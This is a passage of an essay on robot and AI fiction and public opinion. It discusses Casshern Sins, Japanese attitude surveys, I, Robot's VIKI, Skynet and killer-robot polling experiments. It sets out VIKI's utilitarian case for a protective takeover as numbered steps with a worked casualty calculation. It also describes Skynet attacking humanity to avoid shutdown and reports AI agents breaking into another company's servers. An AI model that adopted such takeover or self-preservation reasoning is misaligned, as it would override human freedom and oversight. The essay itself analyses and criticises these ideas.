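The 24-episode series *Casshern Sins* (2008) is a complete reimagining, according to Cooper's *Casshern Sins* (2010). Robots already rule, but their world is collapsing. SciFi Japan's *CASSHERN SINS Now on Region 1 DVD and Blu-ray* explains that Casshern is now an assassin who has lost his memory. By killing Luna, he has set off a decay that makes robots rust and die, and many of them want to devour him because they hope it will save them. The series is mainly about guilt and mortality, and how the robots came to power hardly matters. The Fandom Post suggests treating it as an alternative ending to the 1973 series, for anyone willing to ignore the last episode.

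### Whether fiction made the Japanese fond of robots

The hero of the original series is a machine, and he tells people that not all robots are bad. Writers often cite heroes like him to explain why the Japanese supposedly like robots more than Westerners do. In *Driving the Robotics Age* (2016), an article in the Japanese government magazine Highlighting Japan, Hikawa presents the history of robot anime as one reason for Japan's global reputation as a "robot country", but that reputation isn't evidence of what Japanese people think of robots.

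Hikawa makes a fuller case in the 2013 history of the genre that he edited for Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs. He argues that the Japanese see robots as characters rather than simply as machines, and he dates the television boom to the first episode of *Astro Boy* on 1 January 1963. He adds that many Japanese scientists and engineers trace their fascination with machinery to robot anime, toys and models. This is plausible evidence of an influence on careers, but people who build robots for a living are the most likely to have loved them as children, so they can't represent the rest of the audience.

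The genre also includes robots with no will of their own. In *Tetsujin 28-gō*, which Hikawa calls the ancestor of all giant robot shows, a boy operates the robot by remote control. Viewers could adore a machine that obeys its operator and still distrust one that makes its own decisions. Hikawa also notes that robots were popular in Japan before the Second World War. Anime may have prospered partly because its audience already liked robots.

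The supposed difference in attitudes is itself doubtful. *The Influence of People's Culture and Prior Experiences with Aibo on Their Attitude towards Robots* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007) reports a survey of 467 people in seven countries. They answered 14 questions about their unease with interacting with robots, with robots' influence on society, and with robots that have emotions. The Americans were the most positive and the Mexicans the most negative, while the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype predicts. The researchers suggested that greater exposure to robots, including in the media, may have made the Japanese more aware of what robots can't do.

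The survey averaged only about 67 people per country. Around half of the participants came from universities and the rest from online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog. Members of those communities liked robots more than the other participants did, so the survey can't reliably rank countries. But it is evidence against the idea that the Japanese like robots so much more than other people do that any survey would show the difference.

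People may also hide their fears when answering a questionnaire, or be unaware of them. For *Does Japan Really Have Robot Mania?* (2009), MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho therefore gave staff at an American and a Japanese university sorting tasks that measured how quickly they paired robots or humans with other ideas. Someone who finds robots threatening should pair them with weapons faster than with harmless things. The Japanese academics had much more experience of robots, but both groups associated humans more strongly with pleasant things and robots more strongly with weapons. Academics aren't typical of either country, but these results give no sign that growing up with *Astro Boy* had removed the association between robots and danger.

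Even a large difference between Japan and the West wouldn't show that fiction caused it. They also differ in religion, population age and how strongly their governments promote robotics. Comparing heavy and light viewers of robot anime within Japan would be more informative.

No study appears to have measured how *Casshan* affected its viewers' opinions of robots or AI. Its influence on other entertainment is easier to trace. The game director Shinji Mikami said it inspired *Vanquish* (2010), in which the player slides across the battlefield at high speed and shoots robots. Mikami wanted to recreate the speed and fighting of *Casshan*, and he didn't mention the pollution in its story.

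## I, Robot: a machine that confines people in order to protect them

BK-1's task in *Casshan* was to repair the environment, and people could get in the way. In *I, Robot* (2004), a computer called VIKI must keep people safe, and it concludes that this requires confining them to their homes. Alex Proyas directed the film for 20th Century Fox, with Will Smith in the lead. Its title and the Three Laws come from Asimov. VIKI explains its reasoning aloud, which gives viewers an unusually clear argument for a protective takeover and a chance to find the mistake in it.

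The film is set in Chicago in 2035. A single company, US Robotics, supplies the robots that work in homes and on the streets, all of which are supposed to obey the Three Laws. When its chief scientist, Alfred Lanning, falls to his death, his colleagues assume he killed himself. Detective Del Spooner suspects Sonny, a robot he finds hiding at the scene, and investigates with Susan Calvin, a younger version of Asimov's robot psychologist. Meanwhile, the company is selling a new model, the NS-5, which stays in constant contact with VIKI, the computer at the company's headquarters. One night the NS-5s destroy the older robots, impose a curfew on major American cities and overpower the police. Spooner, Calvin and Sonny break into the headquarters, where they find the head of the company dead and learn that VIKI has been directing the NS-5s.

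### VIKI's argument

Calvin objects that the Three Laws forbid all this. VIKI's reply appears at length in an essay by Shapiro, *The Zeroth Law of Robotics and the Robot Unconscious*. VIKI says that its understanding of the laws has evolved. People have asked robots to keep them safe, but they wage wars, poison the Earth and can't be trusted with their own survival. To protect humanity, therefore, "some humans must be sacrificed", and people must give up some of their freedoms. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

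1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. If people stay free, they will eventually destroy themselves through war and pollution.
3. The "human being" in the law means humanity as a whole.
4. Robots can prevent the destruction only by taking control, which will do less harm than it prevents.
5. Robots must therefore take control, and they must ignore orders to stop, because preventing harm ranks above obedience.

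The decisive step is reading "a human being" in the First Law as humanity. In its ordinary meaning, the law protects each person separately, so a robot that injures one person has broken it, however many others it has helped. If the law protects humanity instead, a robot can kill somebody and still obey it, as long as the killing reduces the total harm.

The philosopher Christopher Grau (2009) identifies this reasoning as utilitarian in *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, after subtracting the suffering it causes. VIKI's version is cruder, since VIKI talks about survival and hardly mentions happiness.

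### Does the argument hold?

Experts inside and outside the story disagree about whether the Three Laws allow what VIKI does. Mukerji, in *Why moral philosophers should watch sci-fi movies*, sides with Calvin, arguing that VIKI is acting on Asimov's Zeroth Law, which nobody in the film mentions, and can't justify the takeover by the other three. Lanning, who appears after his death as a recorded hologram, calls the Three Laws perfect in dialogue on IMDb's *I, Robot* page, but he also predicts, as Hartley notes in a paper on the film, that they will inevitably lead to revolution. If Mukerji is right, VIKI has broken its rules and engineers need a better way to enforce them, but stricter enforcement would only bring the revolution sooner if Lanning is right.

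Lanning has a point, because the First Law can't always be obeyed as written. Mind Matters' *I, Robot Merges Sci-Fi and Noir Beautifully* (2024) gives the case of one person attacking another. A robot breaks the law whether it endangers the attacker by stopping him or lets the victim come to harm by standing by, so it needs some way to compare the two injuries. But it could do that without treating humanity as a single being. It could restrain the attacker and leave everybody else alone, whereas VIKI also confines people who have never attacked anyone.

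VIKI's prediction that humanity will destroy itself is harder to assess. According to Grau, the film gives no reason to think the prediction is wrong, yet audiences are still supposed to cheer for Spooner. The evidence on screen is mixed. SF Encyclopedia's *I, Robot* (2017) describes the film's Chicago as clean and closer to a utopia than a dystopia, which doesn't suggest a species about to destroy itself. But the last scene takes place on the dry bed of Lake Michigan, so something has gone badly wrong with the environment. Wars and pollution show that people do great harm, but not that they will wipe themselves out, and VIKI offers no date or probability.

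VIKI also has to show that a takeover is necessary and fairly harmless. It says that the robots' best efforts have failed to stop wars, but not what those efforts were. Grau thinks the robots use no more force than they need, and he quotes one that claims to be avoiding human losses. This is too generous to VIKI, because the head of the company has been strangled in his office and robots have already attacked Spooner twice to protect the plan.

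### A worked example

An example with invented figures can separate the moral part of VIKI's argument from the prediction. Suppose that free people face a 2 per cent chance, over one year, of a war that would kill 1 billion of them. That is 20 million expected deaths. A robot takeover would kill 1 million people and reduce the chance of war to 0.1 per cent. The remaining risk of war adds 1 million expected deaths, for a total of 2 million.

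Taking over would require killing a million people first, but it would be expected to save 18 million lives. A machine that only minimises deaths would therefore take over, while one with an absolute ban on harming anyone would refuse.

If the machine had overestimated the chance of war and the true chance was 0.05 per cent, leaving people free would result in 500,000 expected deaths. The takeover would still kill 1 million people, so it would be the worse choice even for a machine whose only goal was to minimise deaths.

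| True chance of war in the year | Expected deaths if people stay free | Expected deaths after a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 20 million | 2 million |
| 0.05 per cent | 0.5 million | just over 1 million |

The bottom right figure assumes that the takeover removes the same share of the risk in both cases, which is 95 per cent.

One fault in the machine's reasoning is that its goal leaves out liberty, so it counts deaths but not confinement. Confining all 8 billion people in the world for a year to save 18 million lives means confining about 444 people for each life saved. People would disagree about whether that is justified, but a machine that gives liberty no weight can't consider the question. Adding liberty to the goal would make takeovers rarer but wouldn't rule them out, because the threat of a big enough war could still outweigh it.

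A second fault is the lack of a constraint, meaning a rule that forbids certain acts even when they would improve the total. To show why people want one, Grau gives the example of a doctor who kills a lonely, unhappy patient and uses the organs to save five others. He also cites the philosopher John Rawls, who objected that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons. The five people's gains don't compensate the dead patient. Grau concludes that robots shouldn't treat people this way, however well they calculate.

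In the example, though, a machine that followed this constraint and refused to kill anyone would allow 18 million more expected deaths than one that took over. An absolute ban would also stop a robot from hurting a murderer to save his victim. Engineers would probably want exceptions, and a machine like VIKI could reinterpret each one.

Overconfidence is a separate fault, because a machine with the right values could still act on a bad forecast. Correcting it doesn't require agreement about morality. In the example, however, the forecast has to be very wrong to change the answer. The two options break even when the true chance of war is about 0.1 per cent, so the machine could overestimate the danger by a factor of almost 19 and still save lives by taking over.

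A longer period also favours the takeover, because the takeover kills its million people once, while the risk of war returns every year. Even if that risk is only 0.05 per cent a year, staying free leads to more expected deaths by the end of the third year. But this assumes that the machine goes on preventing wars without killing anyone else, and that free people never find a way to make war less likely. Both assumptions become less certain over longer periods. The calculation also leaves out that free people can accept more restrictions later, if no war comes first, while people under VIKI can't vote to be released.

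Fixing only one of these faults wouldn't make VIKI safe. Even with an accurate forecast, it would take over whenever doing so would save more lives than it took. A constraint would stop it, but people would have to decide in advance how many deaths they would accept to keep the constraint in place.

### The man the robot saved

Spooner distrusted robots long before he met VIKI. After a road accident, his car and another one sank into a river, and a passing robot had time to save only one person. It calculated that Spooner had a 45 per cent chance of survival and the girl in the other car had 11 per cent, so it saved him. Spooner has never forgiven the robot. He says that 11 per cent was "more than enough" for somebody's child, and that a human being would have known that.

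Grau considers whether Spooner might only be accusing the robot of miscalculating, since a child has more life ahead of her and perhaps more people to mourn her. But counting years of life doesn't change the answer. If Spooner could expect another 45 years and the girl another 70, trying to save him would gain about 20 years on average and trying to save her about 8. Her survival would have to be worth more than four times as much as his to make up for her worse odds.

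Grau thinks Spooner more likely objects to the robot calculating at all. He compares this with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a man can save either his wife or a stranger. If the man first has to work out that morality permits him to save his wife, Williams says, he has had "one thought too many". Grau points out that this objection applies more to people than to robots. A person who follows utilitarianism has to set aside the attachments that make his life his own, but engineers could build a robot that has none. The comparison has another weakness, because the girl was a stranger to both Spooner and the robot.

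Spooner treats the rescue and the takeover as examples of the same cold logic, but the robot at the river harmed nobody, whereas VIKI harms people who were in no immediate danger. The robot could help only one of two people who were already drowning, and it chose the one it was more likely to save, much as doctors do when they have more patients than they can treat. A viewer can therefore defend the robot's choice and still condemn VIKI's. The film encourages its audience to reject both, and near the end Spooner orders Sonny to save Calvin from a fall instead of helping to stop VIKI. This works out only because Spooner manages to destroy the computer himself.

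### A robot that can refuse

Sonny has the Three Laws too, but Lanning built him so that he could choose to disobey them. Lanning had foreseen the takeover but couldn't warn anyone because VIKI was watching him too closely. He therefore made Sonny promise to kill him, expecting his death to bring Spooner to the case. When VIKI explains its plan, Sonny pretends to be convinced, holds a gun to Calvin's head and offers to hand over his friends. Then he winks at Spooner, who had earlier told him that a wink is a sign of trust between people.

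The film's solution to a machine that follows its rules to a terrible conclusion is thus a machine that can break them, which is risky. The freedom that lets Sonny reject VIKI's reading of the laws would also let him reject a sensible one, and he has already used it to kill Lanning, at Lanning's request. He also fools VIKI completely by pretending to agree, and people would find it just as hard to tell whether a robot like Sonny really agreed with them. As Mukerji says, viewers may prefer Sonny to the other robots because they have grown fond of him and not because they have thought the question through.

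Grau's advice is almost the opposite of Lanning's. He suggests that engineers may have a duty not to give robots a self like Sonny's without compelling reasons, because people could wrong such a robot, and it could also do wrong itself. Sonny asks Spooner what he is. Calvin can't bring herself to destroy Sonny when the company orders her to, but nobody in the film worries about switching off VIKI.

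### From murder mystery to summer blockbuster

The film began as a murder mystery by screenwriter Jeff Vintar that had nothing to do with Asimov. After Fox acquired the rights to Asimov's book, the studio had the script rewritten to include the Three Laws and his characters' names. In Vintar's draft screenplay, *I, Robot* (2002), the computer is called Hector and appears as a yellow smiley face. Hector kills a scientist who has built a robot with a living brain. It has calculated that people and machines will merge in about 400 years, ending humanity as people know it, and it assures Spooner, "I am on your side."

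Hector gets around the First Law without changing its meaning. It splits the murder among several robots, giving each a small task, such as opening the victim's mouth or positioning the gun, so that no single robot commits it. VIKI instead changes whom the law protects. Because the draft already credits Asimov's stories, it can't show whether Vintar had the protective motive before he borrowed from them. But the draft includes the motive and not the mass uprising, so the motive came first. According to SF Encyclopedia, Fox later hired a second writer, Akiva Goldsman, to add more action.

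The film earned about $353 million worldwide, on a budget of no more than $120 million, and was the eleventh-highest-grossing film of 2004. Audiences polled by CinemaScore gave it an average grade of A−. Critics liked it less, and only 57 per cent of the 222 reviews collected by Rotten Tomatoes are positive.

Asimov's readers also disagreed about the film. Westfahl (2004), in *A.I.: Artificial Incompetence, or, Robots Just Don't Understand*, predicted that fans would see "an appalling travesty" and reminded them of Asimov's line that violence is the last refuge of the incompetent. The reviewer for ABC News' *I, Robot Delivers More Than the Nuts and Bolts* (2004), who had read Asimov as a child, hadn't expected such a good film. Christianity Today's reviewer was more sympathetic to the studio's problem, finding Asimov's stories fun as mental exercises but not very dramatic.

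According to SF Encyclopedia, the film shows an understanding of Asimov's questions but not of his answers, and its treatment of Calvin supports this judgement. She defends machines that have put humanity's good above that of individuals in "The Evitable Conflict", but helps to destroy one in the film. Asimov had wanted to get away from the *Frankenstein* plot, and the film used his laws to return to it. However, his Machines only took away people's jobs or businesses, and the Calvin of the stories might not have defended a computer that sent robots to fight the police.

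### What the film warns against

Some of those who used the film to warn about AI were already worried about it. One was the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit founded in 2000 and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On the eve of the film's release, it announced a website named "3 Laws Unsafe". Its director, Tyler Emerson (2004), in *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign*, called the film a chance to interest more people in the promise and dangers of AI. He said that constraints like the Three Laws looked extremely dangerous as a way to make AI moral, and that the institute was working on a better approach. The next day the announcement appeared on the technology site Slashdot, in *I, Robot Hits the Theaters*, by tyleremerson and Carr, which drew 639 comments. The post also contained a review of the film, so the comments can't all be counted as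 interest in AI safety.

Others blame people for the disaster. A second review on Mind Matters (2024) treats VIKI's conclusion as a cliché and argues that if an AI program reached it, the programming would be at fault. In *The real danger in "I, Robot" isn't AI. It's humans*, an article for the technology site Freethink, Anslow sees the film as a warning against giving up freedom for safety. He points out that one company makes all the robots and controls them centrally, and that the American military depends on that company. Another character answers "Maybe we did" when Spooner asks why the company didn't just hand the world over "on a silver platter".

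Anslow then uses the film to argue against AI regulation. He says heavy rules could drive out small competitors and open-source developers, leaving a monopoly like US Robotics. He also likens modern calls for strict government control of AI to VIKI's belief that safety requires less freedom.

The film supports Anslow's point about central control. VIKI can take over in one night because every NS-5 takes orders from it, and the robots return to normal as soon as Spooner destroys it. Rival companies with separate systems would have made a takeover harder, though they wouldn't have helped much if all their robots had reasoned as VIKI does. Anslow's case against regulation has less support. The film doesn't blame regulation for the company's monopoly, and governments often use regulation to break monopolies up. Voters can also repeal a bad law, a remedy that people under VIKI's control lack.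 Anslow's comparison would fit a government that used safety as a reason to escape elections or courts, but it doesn't fit every safety rule.

Critics further to the left blamed other villains. The Christian Science Monitor's *Rise of the machines* (2004) suggested that the story means more if the robots are a race of slaves with authoritarian owners, which would make it similar to *R.U.R.* According to Bright Lights Film Journal, the film can undermine the idea that freedom means choosing between consumer goods, despite its own aggressive product placement. Shapiro condemned VIKI's reasoning but thought robots could help humanity with its planetary problems, provided that the people in charge rejected capitalism.

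Emerson used the film's release to warn that the Three Laws would be a dangerous way to control AI, while Anslow used VIKI to warn against centralised power. Viewers persuaded by Emerson would worry more about AI, but those persuaded by Anslow might worry more about the people who want to regulate it. A survey that measured only whether the film made viewers more fearful would not detect this difference.

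## The Terminator as shorthand for AI risk, and a test of its effect

Unlike VIKI, which takes control to protect people, Skynet, the computer network in James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, attacks them to protect itself. Skynet is also much more famous. Generals, journalists and campaigners have used its name, or the film's, for dangers as different as armed drones and runaway software, and some of them think the film is one reason people fear AI. Two political scientists tested part of that idea with a survey about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

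### Why Skynet attacks

The first two films never show Skynet deciding to attack humanity. Instead, characters from the future describe it. In *The Terminator*, the soldier Kyle Reese says the network got smart and decided humanity's fate in a microsecond. *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) gives dates, which an Associated Press article on WTOP recounted in July 2026. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and runs American strategic defence without human decisions. It learns so fast that it becomes self-aware on 29 August. It then attacks Russia to provoke a counterstrike on the United States, and three billion people die.

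The Terminator explains Skynet's motive in a short exchange that NPR's *Cineplexity* played in September 2026. He says that when Skynet became self-aware, its operators panicked and tried to shut it down. "Skynet fights back," says Sarah Connor, the heroine, and he agrees. Skynet is therefore acting in self-defence, though its response is monstrous. It doesn't claim that the war will benefit anyone, whereas Colossus used its missiles to force peace on the survivors.

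Self-defence explains the timing of Skynet's attack better than its scale, since hardly any of the three billion people it killed had tried to switch it off. Skynet apparently sees all of humanity as a threat, which makes some sense if any survivor might try to switch it off later. A viewer could reasonably conclude that a powerful machine may resist being switched off, and that nobody should give one control of nuclear weapons. But Skynet's story would not prepare that viewer for a machine like VIKI, which seizes power because it wants to protect humanity.

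### A name for many dangers

In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of "the Terminator conundrum". According to WTOP, he meant that machines may become able to make and carry out life-or-death decisions before people have agreed on the rules. He compared such a machine to a Terminator with "no conscience". This problem would arise even if every weapon did what its commanders wanted, whereas Skynet is dangerous because it stops obeying them.

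Like Selva, Sir Andrew Pulford invoked the film. As head of Britain's Royal Air Force, he said that "a Terminator 2-type world" in which machines decide for themselves was undoubtedly coming. ICDS's *On Science Fiction and Warfare* (2018), an article from an Estonian defence institute, quotes him as an example of how often officials borrow from science fiction. Its author had never discussed drones or military robots without science fiction coming up, usually *The Terminator*.

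Press coverage often linked campaigners against AI risk to the Terminator, though they hadn't asked for the comparison. Emilia Javorsky directs the Futures programme at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from AI and nuclear weapons. She recalled in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute began talking about AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". This is a recollection, not a count, but it comes from someone who wanted the publicity. She objects that the image suggests malice, which she says AI systems don't have. A reader who dismissed the idea of an evil robot might also have dismissed the institute's actual concerns. The institute has since sponsored competitions for stories and scripts about better futures with AI.

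In the interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts also named *The Terminator* most often as a story that shapes public perception of AI, ahead of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. One interviewee described the fear of robots taking over as inspired by science fiction, though perhaps legitimate to some extent. The interviews are good evidence that experts believe the film influences the public, but much weaker evidence that it does, because the experts were describing what other people think and may have been relying on the same familiar example as everyone else.

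In July 2026 people applied the name Skynet, previously used for weapons, to software. Agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. WTOP presented "Skynet Day" as the new shorthand for 22 July, when the incident alarmed people around the world, but didn't say who coined the phrase. As in the films, AI systems had acted in ways their makers didn't anticipate. But the agents weren't a defence network, and they weren't reacting to an attempt to shut them down, as Skynet was.

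People have used "Terminator" and "Skynet" to refer to obedient weapons, malicious robots and software that exceeds its instructions, so listeners have to work out from context which danger the speaker means. Neither name covers machines that take control for humanity's good, and there is no equally famous name for those.

### Using the name without believing the plot

The Associated Press article that introduced many readers to "Skynet Day" borrowed vocabulary from the Terminator films, but it also assured readers that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand".

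On NPR, the presenter Scott Detrow said he had been thinking about *The Terminator* for about two years, and that Cameron's films now felt like important warnings. He summed up their message as saying that if people give AI too much power, it will seize control and come to kill them. But he didn't think AI was anywhere close to seizing nuclear silos. Detrow seems to accept a general lesson from the films without expecting their plot to come true, so a survey that asked only whether he feared "a Terminator scenario" would probably misclassify him.

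His colleague Geoff Brumfiel, a science correspondent, preferred *Ex Machina* (2014), in which a robot wins a young programmer's trust and then leaves him locked in a building to die. He thought of it when he read the strange messages the agents had exchanged during the Hugging Face break-in, because viewers of the film realise at the end that they never knew what the robot was thinking. He doubted the world was heading for "The Terminator" scenario just yet. His choice of a different film suggests that he started with the worry and looked for a film to match it.

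Detrow made a similar connection after interviewing Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher. Coxon's warning that a rogue system could "utterly dominate us" made him think of *The Matrix*. Both journalists had learned from their own reporting, not from films, that there was something to worry about. The films helped them picture it and may have made the warnings more frightening.

The name Skynet can also lose nearly all its meaning. After journalists revealed that the Israeli military was using Lavender, a system that scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants, one Reddit user joked that Skynet had arrived under a pleasant name. The military says analysts examine the targets independently. Lavender raises serious questions about who dies and who checks the scores, but it doesn't rebel against anyone, as Skynet does. The joke shows that the user finds Lavender sinister but explains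 very little about why.

Cameron comes closest to treating the plot as a forecast. In 2023 he called the use of AI in weapons the biggest danger, and in a 2024 video he said "the Skynet problem" was real.

It is harder to establish whether Cameron's films gave other people their fears. Paul Scharre, author of *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, has wondered how the debate would differ if Cameron had never made the films, and whether people would fear such weapons at all without science fiction. ICDS quotes him and asserts that the influence on the public is larger than most researchers realise, but does not measure it. Researchers can test whether imagery from *The Terminator* changes people's answers today, though they cannot test how opinion would have developed without the film.

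### The quarrel over "killer robots"

The debate that interested Scharre had become political in 2012, when Human Rights Watch called for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons in its report *Losing Humanity*. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of non-governmental organisations, began work the following spring. Opponents accused the campaigners of scaremongering. Gregory McNeal wrote in Forbes that the "killer robots" meme was central to a strategy of scare tactics on a legally and technically complex issue.

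The accusation mattered because the campaigners were using public opinion as a legal argument. The Martens clause, a passage in the Hague Conventions on the laws of war, refers to the "dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule applies. If most people found autonomous weapons abhorrent, the campaigners could argue that the law already disfavored such weapons. That argument would be much weaker if the campaigners had produced the revulsion themselves with a phrase borrowed from films.

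For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), the political scientist Charli Carpenter interviewed leading figures in the campaign and attended its main events. She was interested in fiction's constitutive effects, meaning how it shapes what people are able to imagine or discuss, whether or not it changes any particular opinion. Her earlier blog post, *Friday Nerd Blegging*, described one such use among policy specialists, which an opinion poll would not detect. A silly reference to science fiction can ease the tension in an argument and remind people on opposite sides that they are fellow enthusiasts.

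She also found that journalists and independent bloggers supplied most of the science fiction, not the campaign's member organisations. That makes the campaigners less responsible for it, but they told her they had chosen the phrase "killer robots" mainly to interest the media, and they must have known what pictures editors would put beside it. In 2014 Mary Wareham, one of the campaign's leaders, even posted an article on its website titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages".

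By then Carpenter had evidence that opposition to the weapons was widespread. In her 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, 55 per cent of the sample opposed autonomous weapons, including 39 per cent of the sample who opposed them strongly. Nearly 20 per cent weren't sure. *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reported that military personnel, veterans and their families were more opposed than the general public, and that active-duty troops were the most opposed of all. People who know the armed forces well should depend less on films for their picture of war, so this is evidence against the idea that the opposition comes only from fantasies inspired by films. The result for active-duty troops is uncertain, though, because a sample of 1,000 Americans would have included only a few of them.

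### The experiment

Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then examined the influence of science fiction directly in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), which they summarised for the politics website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots.

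In the survey, some people answered questions about "killer robots", while others read a more neutral description of the same weapons. If the campaign's language was frightening the public, the first group should have been more opposed. To test for priming, Young and Carpenter also asked half of the sample about films before asking about weapons, and the other half afterwards.

In the sample as a whole, neither saying "killer robots" instead of "autonomous weapons" nor taking people through a list of films first made a significant difference to how hostile they were. An earlier analysis by Carpenter, in 2013, also found almost no effect of wording, with 500 people in each group. Both analyses used samples of 1,000 Americans, so they may draw on the same survey and shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

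This null result is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. With 500 people in each half and opinion split fairly evenly, chance alone can produce a gap of about 6 percentage points between the halves. The survey would probably have missed a 2 or 3 point rise in opposition caused by the list of films, though it would almost certainly have detected a 15-point rise. The phrase "killer robots" might also have frightened some people and seemed too comical to others to take seriously, so that the two effects cancelled out. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the accusation that campaigners had created the opposition by choosing a scary name.

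The only exception was a small group of devoted fans who had seen a lot of science fiction. They were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger still if the film questions came first. Young and Carpenter call this effect strong, but their summary doesn't give its size.

The link between viewing and opposition is only a correlation. Education or interest in the news may explain part of it, since Carpenter's 2013 survey found more opposition among better-educated people and those who followed the news closely.

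The order of the questions, by contrast, didn't depend on people's tastes. If fans who saw the film questions first were more opposed than other fans, being reminded of the films is a plausible cause. This would be an availability effect, and it makes sense that fans would show it most, because a list of titles reminds them of more scenes than it does people who have seen little of the films.

But comparisons between small groups are unreliable. If the most devoted fans were a tenth of the sample, there would be 100 of them, with 50 in each half, and chance alone could produce a gap of about 20 points. A real effect of that size would be hard to distinguish from chance among the fans, and it would raise opposition in the whole sample by only 2 points, too little to notice. The fans are also hard to identify, because half of the sample reported their viewing after giving their views on weapons,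 and someone who had just condemned killer robots might have remembered more films about them.

The survey also let people explain their opinions in their own words. Few mentioned science fiction, and moral, philosophical or tactical reasons were more common. According to a separate article on Good Authority, supporters mostly hoped the weapons would save American lives, and only a few mentioned foreign civilians. Young and Carpenter concluded that legitimate fears about the weapons explain the opposition better than scaremongering does.

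That is probably right about the campaign's language, but the experiment can't settle Scharre's question. If decades of films had made all Americans somewhat more hostile to armed robots, both halves of the sample would show the effect equally. A person who picked up that hostility from films long ago might also sincerely give a moral reason for it now.

### How firm is the opposition?

Another political scientist, Michael Horowitz, thought that Carpenter's original survey made the public look more settled than it was. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), he asked a version of her question and got a similar answer, with 48 per cent opposed and 38 per cent in favour. Support rose when he told other respondents, for example, that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. He concluded that it was too early to say that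 autonomous weapons violated the public conscience.

Carpenter objected that Horowitz had measured something else. Nearly all of his scenarios gave people reasons to approve of the weapons, and none described a robot that malfunctioned or killed civilians. If she had primed people with stories of robots turning on their masters, she said, he would have been the first to complain. She also argued that conscience means what people think is right, and that he had asked them to consider only what was useful. She thought it was best to ask a neutral question and let people explain their answers.

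Horowitz replied that he had chosen favourable scenarios because her survey had already found opposition and he wanted to know how far it extended. He doubted that a neutral question reveals a firm opinion on a subject most people have hardly considered. Their views will form as politicians and campaigners argue, so he thought an experiment that supplies arguments may better predict the eventual debate. He also said that people often can't articulate their moral attitudes. This is a reason for caution about Young and Carpenter's written answers too, because someone who doesn't mention *The Terminator* may have been influenced by it without knowing.

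Carpenter replied in the comments that Horowitz had asked people to switch off their consciences long enough to complete his survey. Her argument about the law is stronger, since a weapon's usefulness doesn't show that people find it morally acceptable. Horowitz has a good case on the psychology, because opinions that change so easily don't reliably predict what people will think during a war. A more recent study, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, describes the same unresolved conflict between surveys that find opposition and American experiments in which support depends on the context. It adds that the experiments often involve terrorist targets, which may inflate approval.

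In Horowitz's study, telling people that a weapon would save soldiers changed their answers, while reminding people of science fiction in the film experiment made no clear difference except among fans. The null result in the film experiment is therefore unlikely to mean that people had already made up their minds. The comparison is rough, because Horowitz used a convenience sample and a direct argument is a stronger intervention than a list of titles. But it suggests that people give more weight to the practical case for a weapon than to a film they have just been reminded of.

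### From weapons to takeover

People can oppose autonomous weapons without expecting an AI takeover. They may worry that a robot could mistake a farmer for a fighter, or that nobody would be responsible for the mistake. A film could therefore make a takeover seem more likely without changing opinions about weapons, and Young and Carpenter's survey would not have detected that effect. Films may also influence beliefs about takeover more than opinions about weapons, since people know about war from the news and from relatives who have served, but for decades they knew about rogue AI almost entirely from stories.

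Researchers still use *The Terminator* to explain opinions about weapons. *Adopting AI* (2023) reports American surveys from 2018 and 2020 in which support for autonomous weapons was low, even compared with support for using AI in cyber defence. Average support rose from 2.03 to 2.31 on the survey's scale when the question described a situation as highly important to national security. The paper suggests films such as *The Terminator* and general ethical concerns as possible reasons for the low support, but doesn't test whether the films influenced it.

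The gap between weapons and cyber defence complicates the explanation, because Skynet begins as a defence network and causes most of its deaths with ordinary nuclear missiles. Anyone who reasoned from the plot should worry at least as much about handing a country's defences to software as about a robot with a gun. If the film does explain the gap, people have probably remembered Arnold Schwarzenegger's metal skeleton and forgotten the computer that sent it. Horowitz pointed out in his reply to Carpenter that a question about autonomous weapons mixes people's views of autonomy with their views of weapons, so people may also just dislike weapons more than computer security.

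There is even less evidence from outside the United States. Bode et al. (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, observe that scholars have catalogued the stories people tell about intelligent machines but know relatively little about whether those stories influence the public in different countries. Most studies of opinion on AI weapons have covered a single country, usually a Western one.

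Young and Carpenter also published their experiment four years before the release of ChatGPT, when few of their respondents could have talked with a capable AI system. The experiment would be harder to repeat now. Researchers could still ask half of a sample about films first, but the other half would have seen Skynet mentioned in news reports about real software. If those respondents said they feared Skynet, they might be thinking of the film, the break-in at Hugging Face, or both.

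## Two US presidents who watched a film: WarGames and Mission: Impossible

Young and Carpenter looked for an effect on a thousand members of the public. A film could also matter by reaching one person with the power to act on it, and people have claimed that this happened with two US presidents. Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* in June 1983 and signed a directive on computer security 15 months later. Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* in 2023, the year he signed an executive order on AI. The claim in both cases is that a film changed what a government did, whereas officials who speak of a "Terminator" future may only be using the film's name for a worry they already have.

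A film could have changed policy by prompting a president to ask a question that nobody at his level was asking, or by speeding up work that officials had already begun. It could also have changed nothing, with the account of the screening repeated only because it makes a good story. To tell which happened, one has to know what officials were doing before the screening and judge what they would have done without it.

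### Reagan's question

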